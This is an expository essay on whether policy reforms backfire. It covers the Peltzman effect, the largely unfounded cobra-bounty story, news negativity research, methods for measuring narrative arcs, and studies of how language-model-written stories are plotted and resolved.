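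Strictly speaking, Peltzman claimed that the safety rules were futile, because on his account total deaths stayed about the same. Suppose car crashes kill 100 occupants and 20 other people each year, and new equipment cuts an occupant's chance of dying in a crash by 40%. If driving doesn't change, deaths fall from 120 to 80. If people drive more recklessly and have 10% more crashes of every kind, deaths still fall to 88. Crashes would have to increase by half to bring deaths back to 120, and by more than half for the rules to backfire.

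Later researchers found smaller responses than Peltzman had. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving in American data over time, but concluded that the protection built into the cars appeared to far outweigh it. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used data on belt use in every US jurisdiction. Drivers may be more likely to buckle up where roads are dangerous, which could skew a simple comparison, so Cohen and Einav studied changes in belt use caused by new laws. They found that greater use reduced total deaths, though by much less than the government's road safety agency had estimated. They found no significant support for the theory that belts make people drive more dangerously.

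The behaviour Peltzman described does occur. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* cites studies in which drivers with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front more closely. It also cites a 2010 study of NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, where a compulsory head-and-neck restraint almost eliminated serious driver injuries while accidents per race rose. A writer could truthfully report that the device led to more crashes and leave readers thinking it had backfired, even though it succeeded in protecting drivers.

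Peltzman's own view is more moderate than the views people often cite him for, and he never advised anyone to stop wearing a seat belt. In an interview for Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he called the seat-belt research "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who submitted it today to redo it. He still defends the idea that people respond to regulation in ways that offset it, and says his critics dispute only the size of the response.

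### The cobras of Delhi

Peltzman had data, but there is little historical evidence for the story of the "cobra effect", according to The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019). In the story, the British rulers of Delhi offer a bounty for dead cobras, and locals breed cobras to collect it. When the government cancels the bounty, the breeders release their worthless snakes, and the city ends up with more cobras than before. The article reports that economists tell the story to argue that governments should intervene only when absolutely necessary.

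The Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* traces the breeding claim to newspapers and official papers, mostly about places other than Delhi. In 1872 the government of Madras began paying two annas for each venomous snake. The monthly count rose from 74 in March 1872 to 425,057 a year later, and in May 1873 the government halved the reward and restricted it to cobras. That September a newspaper mentioned an allegation that people were breeding cobras for the money, but its correspondent doubted it because there was so much wild land full of snakes for anyone to catch.

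Officials nonetheless began to treat the rumour as a reason not to act. In 1877 the government of Bombay, citing no cases, decided against higher rewards because they would "put a premium on breeding" snakes. Ten years later it consulted the Bombay Natural History Society, whose secretary called such breeding "highly improbable". He suspected the rumour had started because people who found snake eggs kept them until they hatched, in case the young were venomous and earned a reward. Sir Joseph Fayrer, a leading authority on snakebite, rejected the breeding objection again in 1891, arguing that the snakes grew too slowly for breeding to be profitable.

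The Friends of Snakes Society, a snake-rescue organisation, has an obvious interest in the subject, but it gives dates and references for the documents it quotes. It found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution. Someone may still have bred cobras for the bounty, but that alone would be fraud. The bounty would have backfired only if a release had left more snakes than before, and none of the nineteenth-century passages the society quotes mentions such a release. The German economist Horst Siebert named the effect in 2001, and the anecdote now circulates far more widely than Fayrer's objection to it.

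### What news editors choose

Journalists also have reasons to prefer stories about reforms that go wrong. In *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965), Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge proposed twelve factors that make an event more likely to become news, and examined how four Norwegian newspapers had covered crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. One factor was negativity, and they argued that bad events suit a daily paper because they happen quickly. Bringing up a child takes years, for example, while an accident can kill an adult in a moment. A reform that slowly improves children's health may never be news on any particular day, whereas a building collapse or an agency's bankruptcy is news when it happens.

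Two of their other factors fit the backfire plot unusually well. Editors favour unexpected events, and they also favour events that match what they already expect of the world. Galtung and Ruge reconciled the two by suggesting that news should be surprising within a familiar frame. A housing law that makes people homeless fits this description, because the outcome is surprising but the story of a reform that backfires is familiar.

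Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill tested the list in *What Is News? Galtung and Ruge Revisited* (2001), using more than 1,200 leading stories from three British national newspapers. They objected that Galtung and Ruge had looked only at foreign crises, which are bound to be grim. Their list of ten news values kept bad news but added good news, celebrity, entertainment and the newspaper's own agenda. Their 2017 revision added conflict and drama, among others, and again included good news. Newspapers do print successes, but both studies examined only published stories, so they can't show how many successful reforms editors ignored.

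Audiences encourage the emphasis on bad news, though less strongly than journalists commonly believe. Stuart Soroka, Patrick Fournier and Lilach Nir (2019) showed 1,156 people in 17 countries seven BBC World News reports in random order while sensors recorded their heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with arousal. On average, people reacted more strongly to negative reports than to positive ones, but individuals varied so much that the researchers saw room for more positive news. Being more alert during a report also doesn't mean that a person wants to watch it.

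In *Negativity Drives Online News Consumption*, Claire Robertson and colleagues (2023) measured how the wording of headlines affects clicks. The website Upworthy had shown different visitors different headlines for the same story, and the researchers analysed about 105,000 of these headlines, which had received 5.7 million clicks from more than 370 million displays. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and positive words lowered it. Since people clicked on only about 1.5% of the headlines they saw, one more negative word brought roughly 35 extra clicks per 100,000 displays. The effect on any one reader is tiny, but it gives an editor with millions of readers a real incentive to use negative words. Because the story stayed the same, the experiment is good evidence about wording, but it doesn't show that readers prefer stories about failed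 reforms.

### Coverage of success and failure

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of the news, which would take reforms with known outcomes, such as the i3 projects, and count how much coverage each kind of outcome received. The closest comparison concerns election promises. In *Media Coverage of Campaign Promises Throughout the Electoral Cycle* (2020), Stefan Müller analysed newspapers from Australia, Britain, Canada and Ireland between 1979 and 2017, and found at least twice as much coverage of broken promises as of fulfilled ones. Robert Thomson and colleagues (2017) had checked more than 20,000 pledges in 12 countries and found that in most of those countries, governing parties at least partly kept a majority of their pledges. Newspapers therefore seem to give more coverage to broken promises even though kept ones are more common. But a broken promise usually means a reform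 that never happened, so Müller's result shows a preference for covering political failure in general, not reforms that backfire.

Bruce Sacerdote, Ranjan Sehgal and Molly Cook (2020) found that roughly nine in ten Covid-19 stories in large American outlets were negative in tone, against about half in large outlets elsewhere. The American stories remained unusually negative on subjects with encouraging developments, such as vaccine trials and school reopenings. Even while new cases were falling, these outlets published more than five stories about rising cases for each one about falling cases. The difference between countries suggests that negativity is partly a habit of particular newsrooms, which matters for a model trained largely on English-language text.

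News outlets also publish optimistic stories about reform, which these studies can miss. Barshay says that education journalism is "chock full" of stories promoting new ideas for fixing schools, and that philanthropic funders want more articles about solutions. Reporters often write about a programme when it launches, before anyone can know the outcome. If they return only when something goes wrong, readers will see hopeful launches and later failures, but very little about the programmes that carried on and made no measurable difference.

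### What a model might learn from this

The following is inference, because nobody has traced a model's backfire plots to the news in its training text. How often people write about something can be very different from how often it happens. Suppose that out of 100 reforms, 30 help, 66 make no difference and 4 do harm, and that newspapers publish two articles about each success, one about each reform that does nothing and 20 about each backfire. The backfires are 4% of the reforms but 80 of the 206 articles, or 39%. A model that reproduced the proportions in the articles would make backfires seem about ten times as common as they are.

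It would not necessarily lean to one side. If half of those reforms are left-coded and half right-coded, with the same mix of outcomes and the same coverage, the asymmetry gap is zero. If newspapers instead publish only 10 articles about each right-coded backfire, backfires make up about 39% of the articles on left-coded reforms and 24% of those on right-coded ones, a 15-point gap due entirely to coverage. The gap could just as easily run the other way. Reporters pay most attention to governments in office, so its direction might depend on which parties governed during the years that supplied most of the text.

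Research journals would pull a model in the opposite direction, because they publish too many successes. The same model might therefore be too hopeful when summarising the evidence on a school programme and too gloomy when writing a newspaper feature about it. Repetition could also matter, because each retelling of the cobra story makes a model more likely to follow its opening with its ending, and even a correction repeats most of the story in order to debunk it.

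## How researchers measure the shape of a story

Language models learn some plots from news articles and many others from fiction. Nobody can read tens of thousands of novels and note how every plan in them turns out, so researchers have written programs that measure something simpler, the narrative arc, which is the rise and fall of fortune or emotional tone over a story. The novelist Kurt Vonnegut proposed the idea in a master's thesis that his university rejected. He drew stories as curves, plotting good or ill fortune against time, and later remarked that people could feed such simple shapes into computers.

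### From words to a curve

Programs usually use the tone of the text as a stand-in for a character's fortune, and measure it with a word list. In one such list, VADER, "lovely" scores 2.8 and "doomed" scores −3.2 on a scale from −4 to 4. The program averages the scores of the words it recognises in one stretch of text, called a window, then moves the window along and repeats. Successive windows overlap, so the curve of averages changes gradually. If a 50,000-word novel has 100 windows of 10,000 words each, they start about 400 words apart, and each shares 96% of its text with the next.

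Suppose a story has seven windows with scores of −2, −1, 1, 3, 2, −1 and −3. It is about a town that adopts a carbon tax, a charge on fuels that release carbon dioxide. The town is smoky and miserable at first, the mood lifts as the campaign for the tax succeeds, and then everything goes wrong. To smooth the curve, a program might replace each score with the average of that score and its two neighbours. The middle five windows become −0.7, 1, 2, 1.3 and −0.7. The peak stays in the fourth window but drops from 3 to 2.

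A program that counts turning points uses the changes in score from one window to the next. In the original scores, these are +1, +2, +2, −1, −3 and −2. The sign switches once, so the story has one reversal, at the fourth window. A program that compares shapes first subtracts each story's average score, then measures how far apart two curves are at each point. A story one point more cheerful throughout would therefore be at a distance of zero from this one. This story's mirror image, which falls and then rises, would be 3.7 points away on average.

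### Six basic arcs

In *The emotional arcs of stories are dominated by six basic shapes*, Reagan, Mitchell and colleagues (2016) computed arcs for 1,327 English-language books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, using 10,000-word windows. They then looked for a small set of curves that could be added together in different amounts to reproduce every book's arc. The first curve alone accounted for 30% of the variation between arcs, and the first 12 accounted for 80%. The six shapes are the first three curves, each taken both the right way up and upside down.

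| Name | Shape | Share of books closest to it | Median downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rags to riches | rise | 10.0% | 80 |
| Tragedy | fall | 30.7% | 83 |
| Man in a hole | fall, rise | 11.2% | 76 |
| Icarus | rise, fall | 12.9% | 97 |
| Cinderella | rise, fall, rise | 5.5% | 89 |
| Oedipus | fall, rise, fall | 10.5% | 94 |

The carbon-tax story is an Icarus, a category that covers any book whose tone rises and then falls. The category's share of about 13% is therefore not the share of human stories with a backfire plot. The shares also depend on the method. When Reagan and colleagues sorted the same books into groups of similar arcs, "man in a hole" accounted for 30% of them instead of 11%. *Time-synchronic comments on video streaming website reveal core structures of audience engagement* found only two typical emotional trajectories in 178 film scripts, and acknowledges that the choice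 of grouping technique affects such results.

To check that the shapes came from storytelling, Reagan and colleagues repeated the analysis on copies of the books with the words shuffled. The shuffled books' arcs varied less than half as much and formed much weaker groups. But shuffling removes slow drift in tone from any cause, not just storytelling. Lines that wander slowly at random break down into much the same basic curves, starting with a slope, then a curve with one bend, then a curve with two. The six shapes may therefore partly reflect how any slowly changing series behaves. The collection also included at least one book that isn't a story, a defence of Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, which was one of the two books closest to "rags to riches".

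### Staging, plot progression and tension

In *The Narrative Arc*, Boyd, Blackburn and Pennebaker (2020) looked for structure in words that carry little emotion. They analysed about 40,000 novels, film scripts and other traditional stories, and found three patterns. The review article *Stories in Action* explains how they measured each one. Articles and prepositions, which help to set a scene, are most common at the start, a pattern they called staging. Pronouns and auxiliary verbs become more common as the plot progresses. In the third pattern, which they called cognitive tension, words such as "think" and "because" are most common in the middle. They took these words as signs that characters are working through a problem.

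Boyd and colleagues found no evidence that stories that followed these patterns closely were more popular. Factual texts had different patterns. In TED talks, for example, the tension words keep increasing until the end, according to Lancaster University's *Authors' 'Invisible' Words Reveal Blueprint for Storytelling*.

These curves don't measure whether things turn out well. Characters could have plenty to think about in the middle of a story whether its carbon tax works or backfires. Boyd's team also looked briefly at emotion, and he told Science Friday that some structures emerged but were much more variable.

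### Whether audiences reward reversals

Knight, Rocklage and Bart (2024), in *Narrative reversals and story success*, tested the old advice that a good story needs turning points. They counted reversals of tone in 3,713 films, 19,339 television episodes, 8,663 novels and 1,133 appeals on the fundraising site GoFundMe. For films, they scored the tone of the subtitles in five-minute windows. Their program counts the tone as rising for as long as each new window scores above the average of the trend so far, and as falling for as long as each scores below it. The average film had about 14 reversals.

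Stories with more and larger reversals did better in all four collections. A film with about three more reversals than average had an IMDb rating 0.17 stars higher out of ten, or 0.09 stars higher once the researchers allowed for budget, genre, length and other features. From the film with the fewest reversals to the one with the most, ratings rose by about 1.4 stars, the same rise the researchers estimate an extra $40 million of budget would bring. Few films are at either extreme, so the difference is usually smaller. The number and size of reversals together explained only about 2% of the differences in film ratings, and less than 1% for television.

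The television result is nonetheless useful because the researchers could compare episodes of the same series, which share writers, style and audience. Episodes with more reversals still had slightly higher ratings. The fundraising result is less reliable because it was less consistent when the researchers changed the size of the windows. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that none of this proves reversals cause success. A skilled writer might produce both more reversals and better dialogue, and audiences might be responding to the dialogue.

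The finding is weak evidence about whether audiences like backfire plots, because the program counts a rescue and a disaster in the same way. If the town in the carbon-tax story recovers, adding two windows with scores of −1 and 2, the story gains a second reversal. Audiences who like reversals would therefore prefer the version with the recovery to the version that stops at the disaster. So would a model, if the raters in its preference training shared that taste.

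The study also controlled for how gloomy the wording was, and that result is more suggestive. Among films, television episodes and novels that were similar on the other measured features, those with gloomier wording were more successful. But a story with gloomy wording can still end well, and the result covers horror films and war novels as well as stories about public policy.

The evidence on whole shapes is weaker still. Reagan and colleagues reported that Icarus, Oedipus and a double "man in a hole" were the most successful arcs, judging by median downloads. Knight and colleagues, however, cite the same study as finding that the basic patterns did not predict success. The figures give some support to both readings. Icarus books had a higher median number of downloads than books with a steady fall (97 against 83), but a slightly lower mean (about 252 against 255). Reagan's team preferred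 medians because a few very popular books heavily affect the means.

### Misread words and false curves

Critics had raised most of the objections to these methods before the six-arc study appeared. In February 2015 the literary scholar Matthew Jockers released Syuzhet, a software package that computes a novel's emotional trajectory, which he offered as a "handy proxy for plot". In *Problems with the Syuzhet Package*, Annie Swafford disputed his conclusion that novels have "six, or possibly seven, archetypal plot shapes". According to Kim in Digital Humanities Quarterly, she objected that the package mishandled negation, satire and sarcasm, and that it scored older novels using the modern meanings of words. It could also count "well" and "like" as signs of happiness when they served only a grammatical function.

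Researchers usually reply that such mistakes cancel out over a long enough text. Reagan (2017), in *Towards a science of human stories*, tested six word lists and found them unsuitable for single sentences but generally reliable for longer texts. Teodorescu and Mohammad (2023), in *Evaluating Emotion Arcs Across Languages*, reached a similar conclusion using 18 datasets in nine languages. *Emotion Granularity from Text* (2024) reports that their word-list arcs matched the true arcs with an accuracy of at least 0.9 when each window averaged 100 or more items, such as tweets.

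Averaging over a wide window cancels out mistakes only if they are random. A satirical story might describe the ruined town throughout in the cheerful language of the council's press releases, and those words would be scored as happy however wide the window. Length is a more common problem, because many of the stories people request from models are far shorter than a 10,000-word window. With 100-word windows, one misread "promise" or "relief" can move the curve.

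Language models track tone in short passages better than word lists do. In *LitArc-Bench*, Su, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked 81 adults to read short literary excerpts in Chinese and rate their feelings after each of seven segments. The curve from a word list typically had a correlation of only 0.26 with the readers' average curve for pleasantness, where 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, which also received the segments one at a time, reached 0.73. A typical reader's curve had a correlation of 0.52 with the average of the other readers. The model followed the ups and downs well but rated the excerpts about 0.7 points less pleasant than readers did on a nine-point scale.

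Smoothing caused a separate dispute. To draw his simple shapes, Jockers used a low-pass filter, which breaks a curve into waves and keeps only the slow ones. Swafford objected that the filter discarded too much information, and Jockers answered that discarding information was the purpose. She also argued that the filter added ripples to the curve. Such a filter can add features because the calculation works as if the story started again as soon as it ended, which pulls the two ends of the curve towards each other.

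A story that steadily gets worse might have scores of 3, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 and −3. An extreme filter that keeps only the slowest wave turns these into about 1, 2.2, 1.8, 0, −1.8, −2.2 and −1. The filtered curve begins with a rise and ends with a recovery that aren't in the story. Ben Schmidt showed that Jockers's filter was distorting the beginnings and ends of plots, and in April 2015 Jockers conceded that it was not working satisfactorily. In *Resurrecting a Low Pass Filter (well, kind of)*, Jockers later described a repair that pads the series before filtering it.

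The six-arc study averaged over wide windows instead, which avoids this fault but can hide brief events. Reagan and colleagues mention that their arc for the last Harry Potter novel doesn't show Harry and Ginny's first kiss. An arc for a story about a carbon tax could also fail to show a one-paragraph revelation that the tax had increased pollution.

### Opposite politics with the same arc

Even a perfect measure of tone would not measure plot. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) points out that the nearly plotless novels of Virginia Woolf and Marcel Proust have strong emotional arcs. Reagan and colleagues wrote that very different plots can produce the same fall in tone.

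Suppose the carbon tax in the story drives the town's main factory across the state border, where it burns dirtier coal and the smoke blows back over the town. In a second story, the council cuts taxes to create jobs, then closes the bus service to pay for the cut. Workers can no longer reach the industrial estate, so employers leave and unemployment rises. Both stories could score −2, −1, 1, 3, 2, −1 and −3. In many countries the first reform is left-coded and the second right-coded, but the scores don't show this difference. A third story, in which the carbon tax works until a court strikes it down, could also have the same scores, even though it contains no backfire.

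The arc therefore can't reveal a political lean. Suppose two models each write 100 stories about the carbon tax and 100 about the tax cut. The first makes the carbon tax backfire in 50 stories and the tax cut in 10, while the second does the reverse. If every backfire has a rise-fall arc and no other story does, each model produces 60 such arcs in 200 stories. Yet the asymmetry gap is 40 percentage points for the first model and −40 for the second.

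An arc can also fail to show a backfire. If an opponent of the carbon tax narrates the story, its tone may brighten as the tax fails. Knight and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that good things may happen to bad people. And if the tax makes an already miserable town more so, the tone may fall steadily without any reversal.

Event-based coding avoids these problems by recording what happens in a story. Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, used a simple version to compare human and model-written film synopses. Sixteen people with training in English or story analysis labelled 440 synopses, with three people labelling each one. They chose one of seven arc types and located five events: an opportunity, a change of plans, a point of no return, a major setback and a climax. On a scale where 0 is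 chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.90 for where the events occurred and 0.62 for the arc type. However, when people were tested separately on finding the five events, they succeeded only about 47% of the time.

Under these labels, the disaster in the carbon-tax story and the court case would both count as major setbacks. To tell them apart, a coder must also record which reform took effect, what problem it addressed, what happened to that problem and what the text presents as the cause. Annotators have recorded causes in fiction before. In REMAN, a collection that Su and colleagues cite, they marked who feels an emotion, what it is directed at and what caused it. Identifying causes takes more interpretation than judging tone. A story may show the factory leaving soon after the tax takes effect and never say why, and two careful readers could disagree about whether it presents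 the tax as the cause.

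## What stories written by language models look like

Nobody seems to have recorded, story by story, what happens to reforms in model-written fiction, which is necessary to tell a reform that backfires from one that is defeated in court. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no count of backfire endings, but the search was for studies of stories, so it could more easily have missed a count in histories or policy explainers. Researchers have instead studied how model-written stories are built, how they end and how much they resemble one another. This work gives only indirect evidence about backfires.

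*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It used 300-word stories, set in the United States in 2029, about harms from generative AI such as unemployment and political manipulation. OpenAI's model o3-mini rewrote each story from a prompt that included a policy, such as requiring tech companies to build in safeguards against misuse. A researcher could compare the two versions and count a backfire whenever the policy made the harm worse. This would cover only reforms aimed at AI. The prompts also called for stories that leave interpretation to readers, so a story might not make clear whether the policy caused the harm.

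### Small towns and revived traditions

Rettberg and Wigers describe a default plot in detail. In a typical American story from their 11,800, a woman returns to her small hometown after stressful years in the city. An old friend or neighbour explains the town's trouble, such as a drought, an exodus of residents or a developer's plan to knock down historic buildings. She organises a community event, the town recovers and she decides to stay. Norwegian stories often add a forest spirit who warns that the village is in danger. In one story for Ghana, young people absorbed in their smartphones have forgotten the traditions, so the protagonist holds a festival and teaches everyone the old dances. Of the 50 American stories, 23 have titles that begin with "The Last Train", and 20 of the 50 Norwegian stories are called "The Whispering Pines".

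Rettberg and Wigers conclude that the stories favor stability over change and tradition over growth. Characters don't develop, and society hardly changes apart from a closing announcement that the village has become a beacon of hope or eco-sustainability. The tradition isn't necessarily the country's own. Askeladden, the hero of the best-known Norwegian folktales, leaves home to seek his fortune and never thinks of going back. The generated stories' plots are closer to those of the Hallmark Channel's American television films. Rettberg and Wigers cite a New York Times analysis of 424 of these films, in which 40% of the protagonists returned to the small town where they grew up.

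This plot is conservative in the everyday sense, but its party politics are unclear. Distrust of the big city and respect for heritage are associated with the right in many countries, while greedy developers and villages that live in balance with nature are themes more familiar from the left. Rettberg and Wigers considered whether the nostalgia resembles the fascist myth of a nation's lost glory. They concluded that it lacks the revolution and the extreme nationalism, and noted that the stories never mention the nation itself.

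Many of the stories also show deliberate collective action that works. The protagonist starts a community garden or reopens the railway station, and people's lives improve. In one Palestinian story, soldiers force villagers into a refugee camp, the villagers paint murals and win support around the world, and a peace agreement lets them go home. In a bleaker story, soldiers return with rifles raised during a festival for peace. The festival didn't cause the occupation, though, so the story shows opponents persisting rather than a backfire. If gpt-4o-mini had a strong general tendency to write about good intentions going wrong, we would expect some of the festivals to divide their towns.

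The stories all come from one small model, which produced them in January 2025, so they may not represent what other models write. Rettberg and Wigers also did not read the whole collection, which runs to almost 20 million words. Rettberg read the Norwegian, American, Palestinian and Israeli stories closely, sampled those from many other countries, and found little new after the first ten from each. For the rest, they relied on word counts and on software that assessed the emotion of 50-word summaries. That is enough to identify a dominant plot but not to rule out a rare one. A plot found in 2% of the stories would appear 236 times in the collection, but someone who read ten stories from a country would miss it about four times out of five.

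Another difficulty is that the prompt may have caused the similarity between the plots, a possibility Rettberg and Wigers raise themselves. It read "Write a 1500 word potential American story", with the nationality changed each time, and no version mentioned a reform. They added "potential" because the model had often summarised existing novels without it. When they later tried removing the word, the stories usually came back in each country's own language, and they acknowledge that a single word can have unexpected effects. The nationality may matter more than "potential", since a request for a "Ghanaian story" encourages a writer to mention heritage. Other researchers can check this because the public dataset includes 50 stories with no nationality specified.

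### Stated morals and tidy plots

*StoryScope* covers newer models and much longer stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash inferred a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories, and five models then wrote a story from each prompt: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Including the human originals, there were 61,608 stories, averaging almost 5,000 words. GPT-5.1 compared the six versions for 100 of the prompts and proposed questions that might distinguish them. The researchers reduced these to 304 features, and Gemini 3 Flash answered the resulting questions for every story. In a check of 240 answers, it agreed with two human annotators slightly better than they agreed with each other.

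| Feature | Human stories | Model stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator comments on the themes | 52% | 77% |
| Dialogue serves philosophical debate | 34% | 59% |
| Story resolves through understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| Protagonist's choices drive the resolution | 46% | 69% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Morally ambivalent protagonist | 59% | 38% |

The model figures are averages across the five models. The table can't be used to calculate a backfire rate, because none of the features that best separate human from model stories measures whether a plan achieved its aim. The figure for endings in understanding or acceptance also suggests that such a rate could be hard to measure. A story about a councillor who bans cars from the main street might end when she understands why her neighbours are angry, with no mention of what happened to the traffic. If models often end stories about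 reform this way, both backfires and successes could be rare.

Two smaller differences, each about a third of a point on a five-point scale, have opposite implications for whether models favor backfire plots. Model stories scored higher for having one continuous chain of causes (4.20 against 3.92 for human stories), which suits a backfire plot because it needs a clear link from the reform to the damage. But human stories scored higher for surprises that made readers reinterpret earlier scenes (3.28 against 2.95), and a good backfire plot depends on that kind of surprise.

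*StoryScope*'s prompts may exaggerate some of the contrast, because each one preserved the original story's characters, setting and thematic direction. When a model's narrator states the theme, the model may therefore be repeating its instructions, which the human author never had. The human stories also came from published anthologies, and professional editors may well cut passages that spell out a moral. Amateurs writing from the same prompts might have moralised more.

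The five models also differ. Claude's stories escalate the least and tend to have quiet endings and epilogues. GPT-5.4 subverts readers' expectations in 41% of its stories, compared with 27% to 36% for the other models, and is the most likely to use gossip to move the plot. DeepSeek gives crucial background early, while Kimi has few distinctive habits. Gemini writes the tidiest endings but also the bleakest settings, with 88% of its stories tagged as bleak and oppressive. Model fiction is therefore not uniformly cheerful, though a bleak setting suits a story about a reform that works as well as one about a reform that makes things worse.

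### Happy endings and friendly characters

The impression that language models write only cheerful stories comes largely from older models. Tian and colleagues gave the June 2023 version of GPT-4 the disguised titles, opening situations and genres of recent films, and had it write synopses to compare with human ones. Stories in which the hero's fortunes gradually fall made up 14.6% of the human synopses and 1.3% of GPT-4's. Stories that fall, rise and fall again made up 9.3% of the human synopses and 1.7% of GPT-4's. The Icarus shape, a rise followed by a fall, best fits a promising reform that backfires. If the labels in the study's pie charts follow the order of the legend, this shape made up 4.9% of the human synopses and 2.9% of GPT-4's. In total, about 29% of the human plots ended in a fall, compared with about 6% of GPT-4's.

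More than half of GPT-4's synopses followed the "man in a hole" shape, in which the hero gets into trouble and then out of it. This was the most common shape among the human synopses too, at 31%. GPT-4 also placed the major setback and the climax earlier than the human writers did and spent less time on them. Its protagonists' emotions were less intense and more positive, especially in the second half. Tian and colleagues suggest that preference training pushes a model towards a positive, helpful tone.

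Appel, Malecki and colleagues (*I, ChatGPT*) also found that ChatGPT's stories contained more positive emotion than stories 100 students wrote from similar prompts. The students weren't professional authors, so the difference isn't limited to comparisons with the film industry.

Nonaka and Perry (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures*, compared relationships between characters in human and model-written stories. They divided each story into about a hundred passages, linked any two characters who appeared in the same passage, and used a classifier to label each link positive or negative according to the tone of the passages the pair shared. On average, about 47% of the links in human stories were positive, compared with about 83% for GPT-4o and between 62% and 69% for GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models'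 characters were also more connected, with 34% to 47% of possible pairs linked, compared with 18% in the human stories.

All the stories were science fiction, and the human ones came from Project Gutenberg, whose books are mostly old enough to be out of copyright, so some of the gap may reflect changes in the genre over time. The labels also describe scenes better than they describe relationships. Two friends who spend the story escaping from a flood would have a negative link. Neighbours who comfort each other after a disastrous reform might have a positive one.

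To help show where the blandness comes from, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, compared copies of the open model Olmo from successive stages of training. They cut off human stories at four points, from 40% to 90% of the way through, and had each copy write the rest. With each stage after pre-training, conflict and surprise became rarer and neutral sentences more common. The pace also became more even. In continuations of stories from *The New Yorker*, the jumps between topics were 8% less uneven than in human writing for the base model and 15% less uneven after supervised fine-tuning, and the unevenness fell further in later stages.

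How flat a model's stories look depends on which human writers they are compared with. In the human endings from *The New Yorker*, about 41% of sentences expressed conflict, surprise or curiosity. On StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish a story, the figure was about 23%, so the gap between people and the model was smaller. These results suggest that later training makes a dramatic reversal less likely, but they don't establish it, because the classifier judged one sentence at a time and a model can describe a catastrophe calmly.

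### How alike the models are

*StoryScope* averaged the stories from each of the five models and from the human authors, then measured the distances between the averages. The human average was about 1.6 times as far from the models' averages as those were from one another. In 58% of cases, the human story was the most unusual of the six versions, compared with 17% expected by chance. *StoryScope* also cites several earlier studies that found a loss of variety, including *Artificial Hivemind* (Liwei Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which examined how similar language models' answers to open-ended requests are.

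The models' stories do differ from one another, though. A classifier that used only narrative features, not style, identified which of the six sources had written a story 68% of the time. It most often confused Gemini with DeepSeek. Models that build stories in the same way may still give them different outcomes.

Some of the sameness may arise late in training. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hamilton and Mimno that traced the recurring names, settings and professions in model stories to the data used in preference training rather than the pre-training text. If the same is true of plots, how often reforms backfire in newspapers and novels would be a poor guide to how often they backfire in a model's fiction.

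A default shared across models would matter more than one model's habit, because people couldn't avoid it by switching to another company's model. It would also reach people who never use a model. *StoryScope* reports that the detection company Pangram flagged nearly 20% of a sample of 14,000 self-published novels on Amazon as largely AI-generated.

In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked six models to choose elements for a story rather than write one. They gave GPT-4.1, GPT-5, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max 200 short descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles, in random order, and asked them to pick the 20 most useful for planning a story. The models picked positive turns in a character's life about twice as often as random choice would. But none of the 50 events is a reform that backfires. The closest describes a magician who feels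 that each spell weakens her powers.

The models' choices of setting are evidence against a universal small-town default. They chose urban surroundings almost four times as often as expected and mostly avoided the distant past. One of the few positive turns on the list was a character who returns home after years abroad in search of peace, which is close to the plot Rettberg and Wigers found, but another was a character who lets go of old attachments. The difference between the two studies could come from the models or from the task, since a model that picks a city from a list may still write about a village without one.

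In *Narrative Landscape*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how repetitive the choices were. Two of GPT-5's plans shared about nine of their 20 ingredients on average, compared with about three for Qwen-Max and two for random picking. In one variation, the researchers told GPT-5 to be a cynical writer who shows that "good intentions can always fail or backfire", and in another they told it to be a hopeful one. GPT-5's choices were about equally varied and equally consistent in both cases, but the ingredients were very different. A measure of variety could therefore miss a complete change in how a model's stories treat good intentions. Because the researchers asked for backfires, the experiment doesn't show how often GPT-5 would have chosen them unasked.

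Most of the models in these studies are no longer current. The newest are the five in *StoryScope*, from late 2025 and early 2026, and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer ones since. GPT-4 wrote happy synopses and Gemini 3 Flash wrote bleak settings, which suggests that such tendencies may not last, although the two studies measured different things.

### Backfires inside hopeful stories

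A tendency to avoid unhappy endings and write friendly characters is good evidence that a model doesn't make good intentions backfire by default, at least for the older models. It is much weaker evidence about reform stories, because hardly any of the prompts were about reforms. If 2% of the prompts in a collection were about reforms and all those stories ended in disaster, the overall share of unhappy endings would rise by no more than two percentage points. A model given a prompt that names a controversial policy may also draw more on what people have written about that policy than on its usual story patterns.

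A backfire can also occur in the middle of a story that ends well. In a hypothetical example, a council bans cars from the main street to revive its shops, and trade collapses. A woman returning from the city organises a harvest festival, the council reopens the street, and the shopkeepers celebrate. Tian and colleagues would label this story a "man in a hole", the shape GPT-4 favoured most, and the revived tradition fits the pattern Rettberg and Wigers describe. But the story also contains a backfire plot, because the ban worsened the problem it was meant to solve.

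The stated morals and single-track plots that *StoryScope* found would suit a story of reform that backfires, because its lesson fits in one sentence, such as "the council should have left the street alone." They would suit a story of successful reform equally well. The shortage of morally ambivalent protagonists may matter more, because a reformer who ruins the people she meant to help is hard to present as simply good. A model that tends to write clear heroes might avoid that plot, or it might have a distant council propose the reform and the protagonist undo it. This is speculation, but a researcher could test it by recording who proposes each reform.

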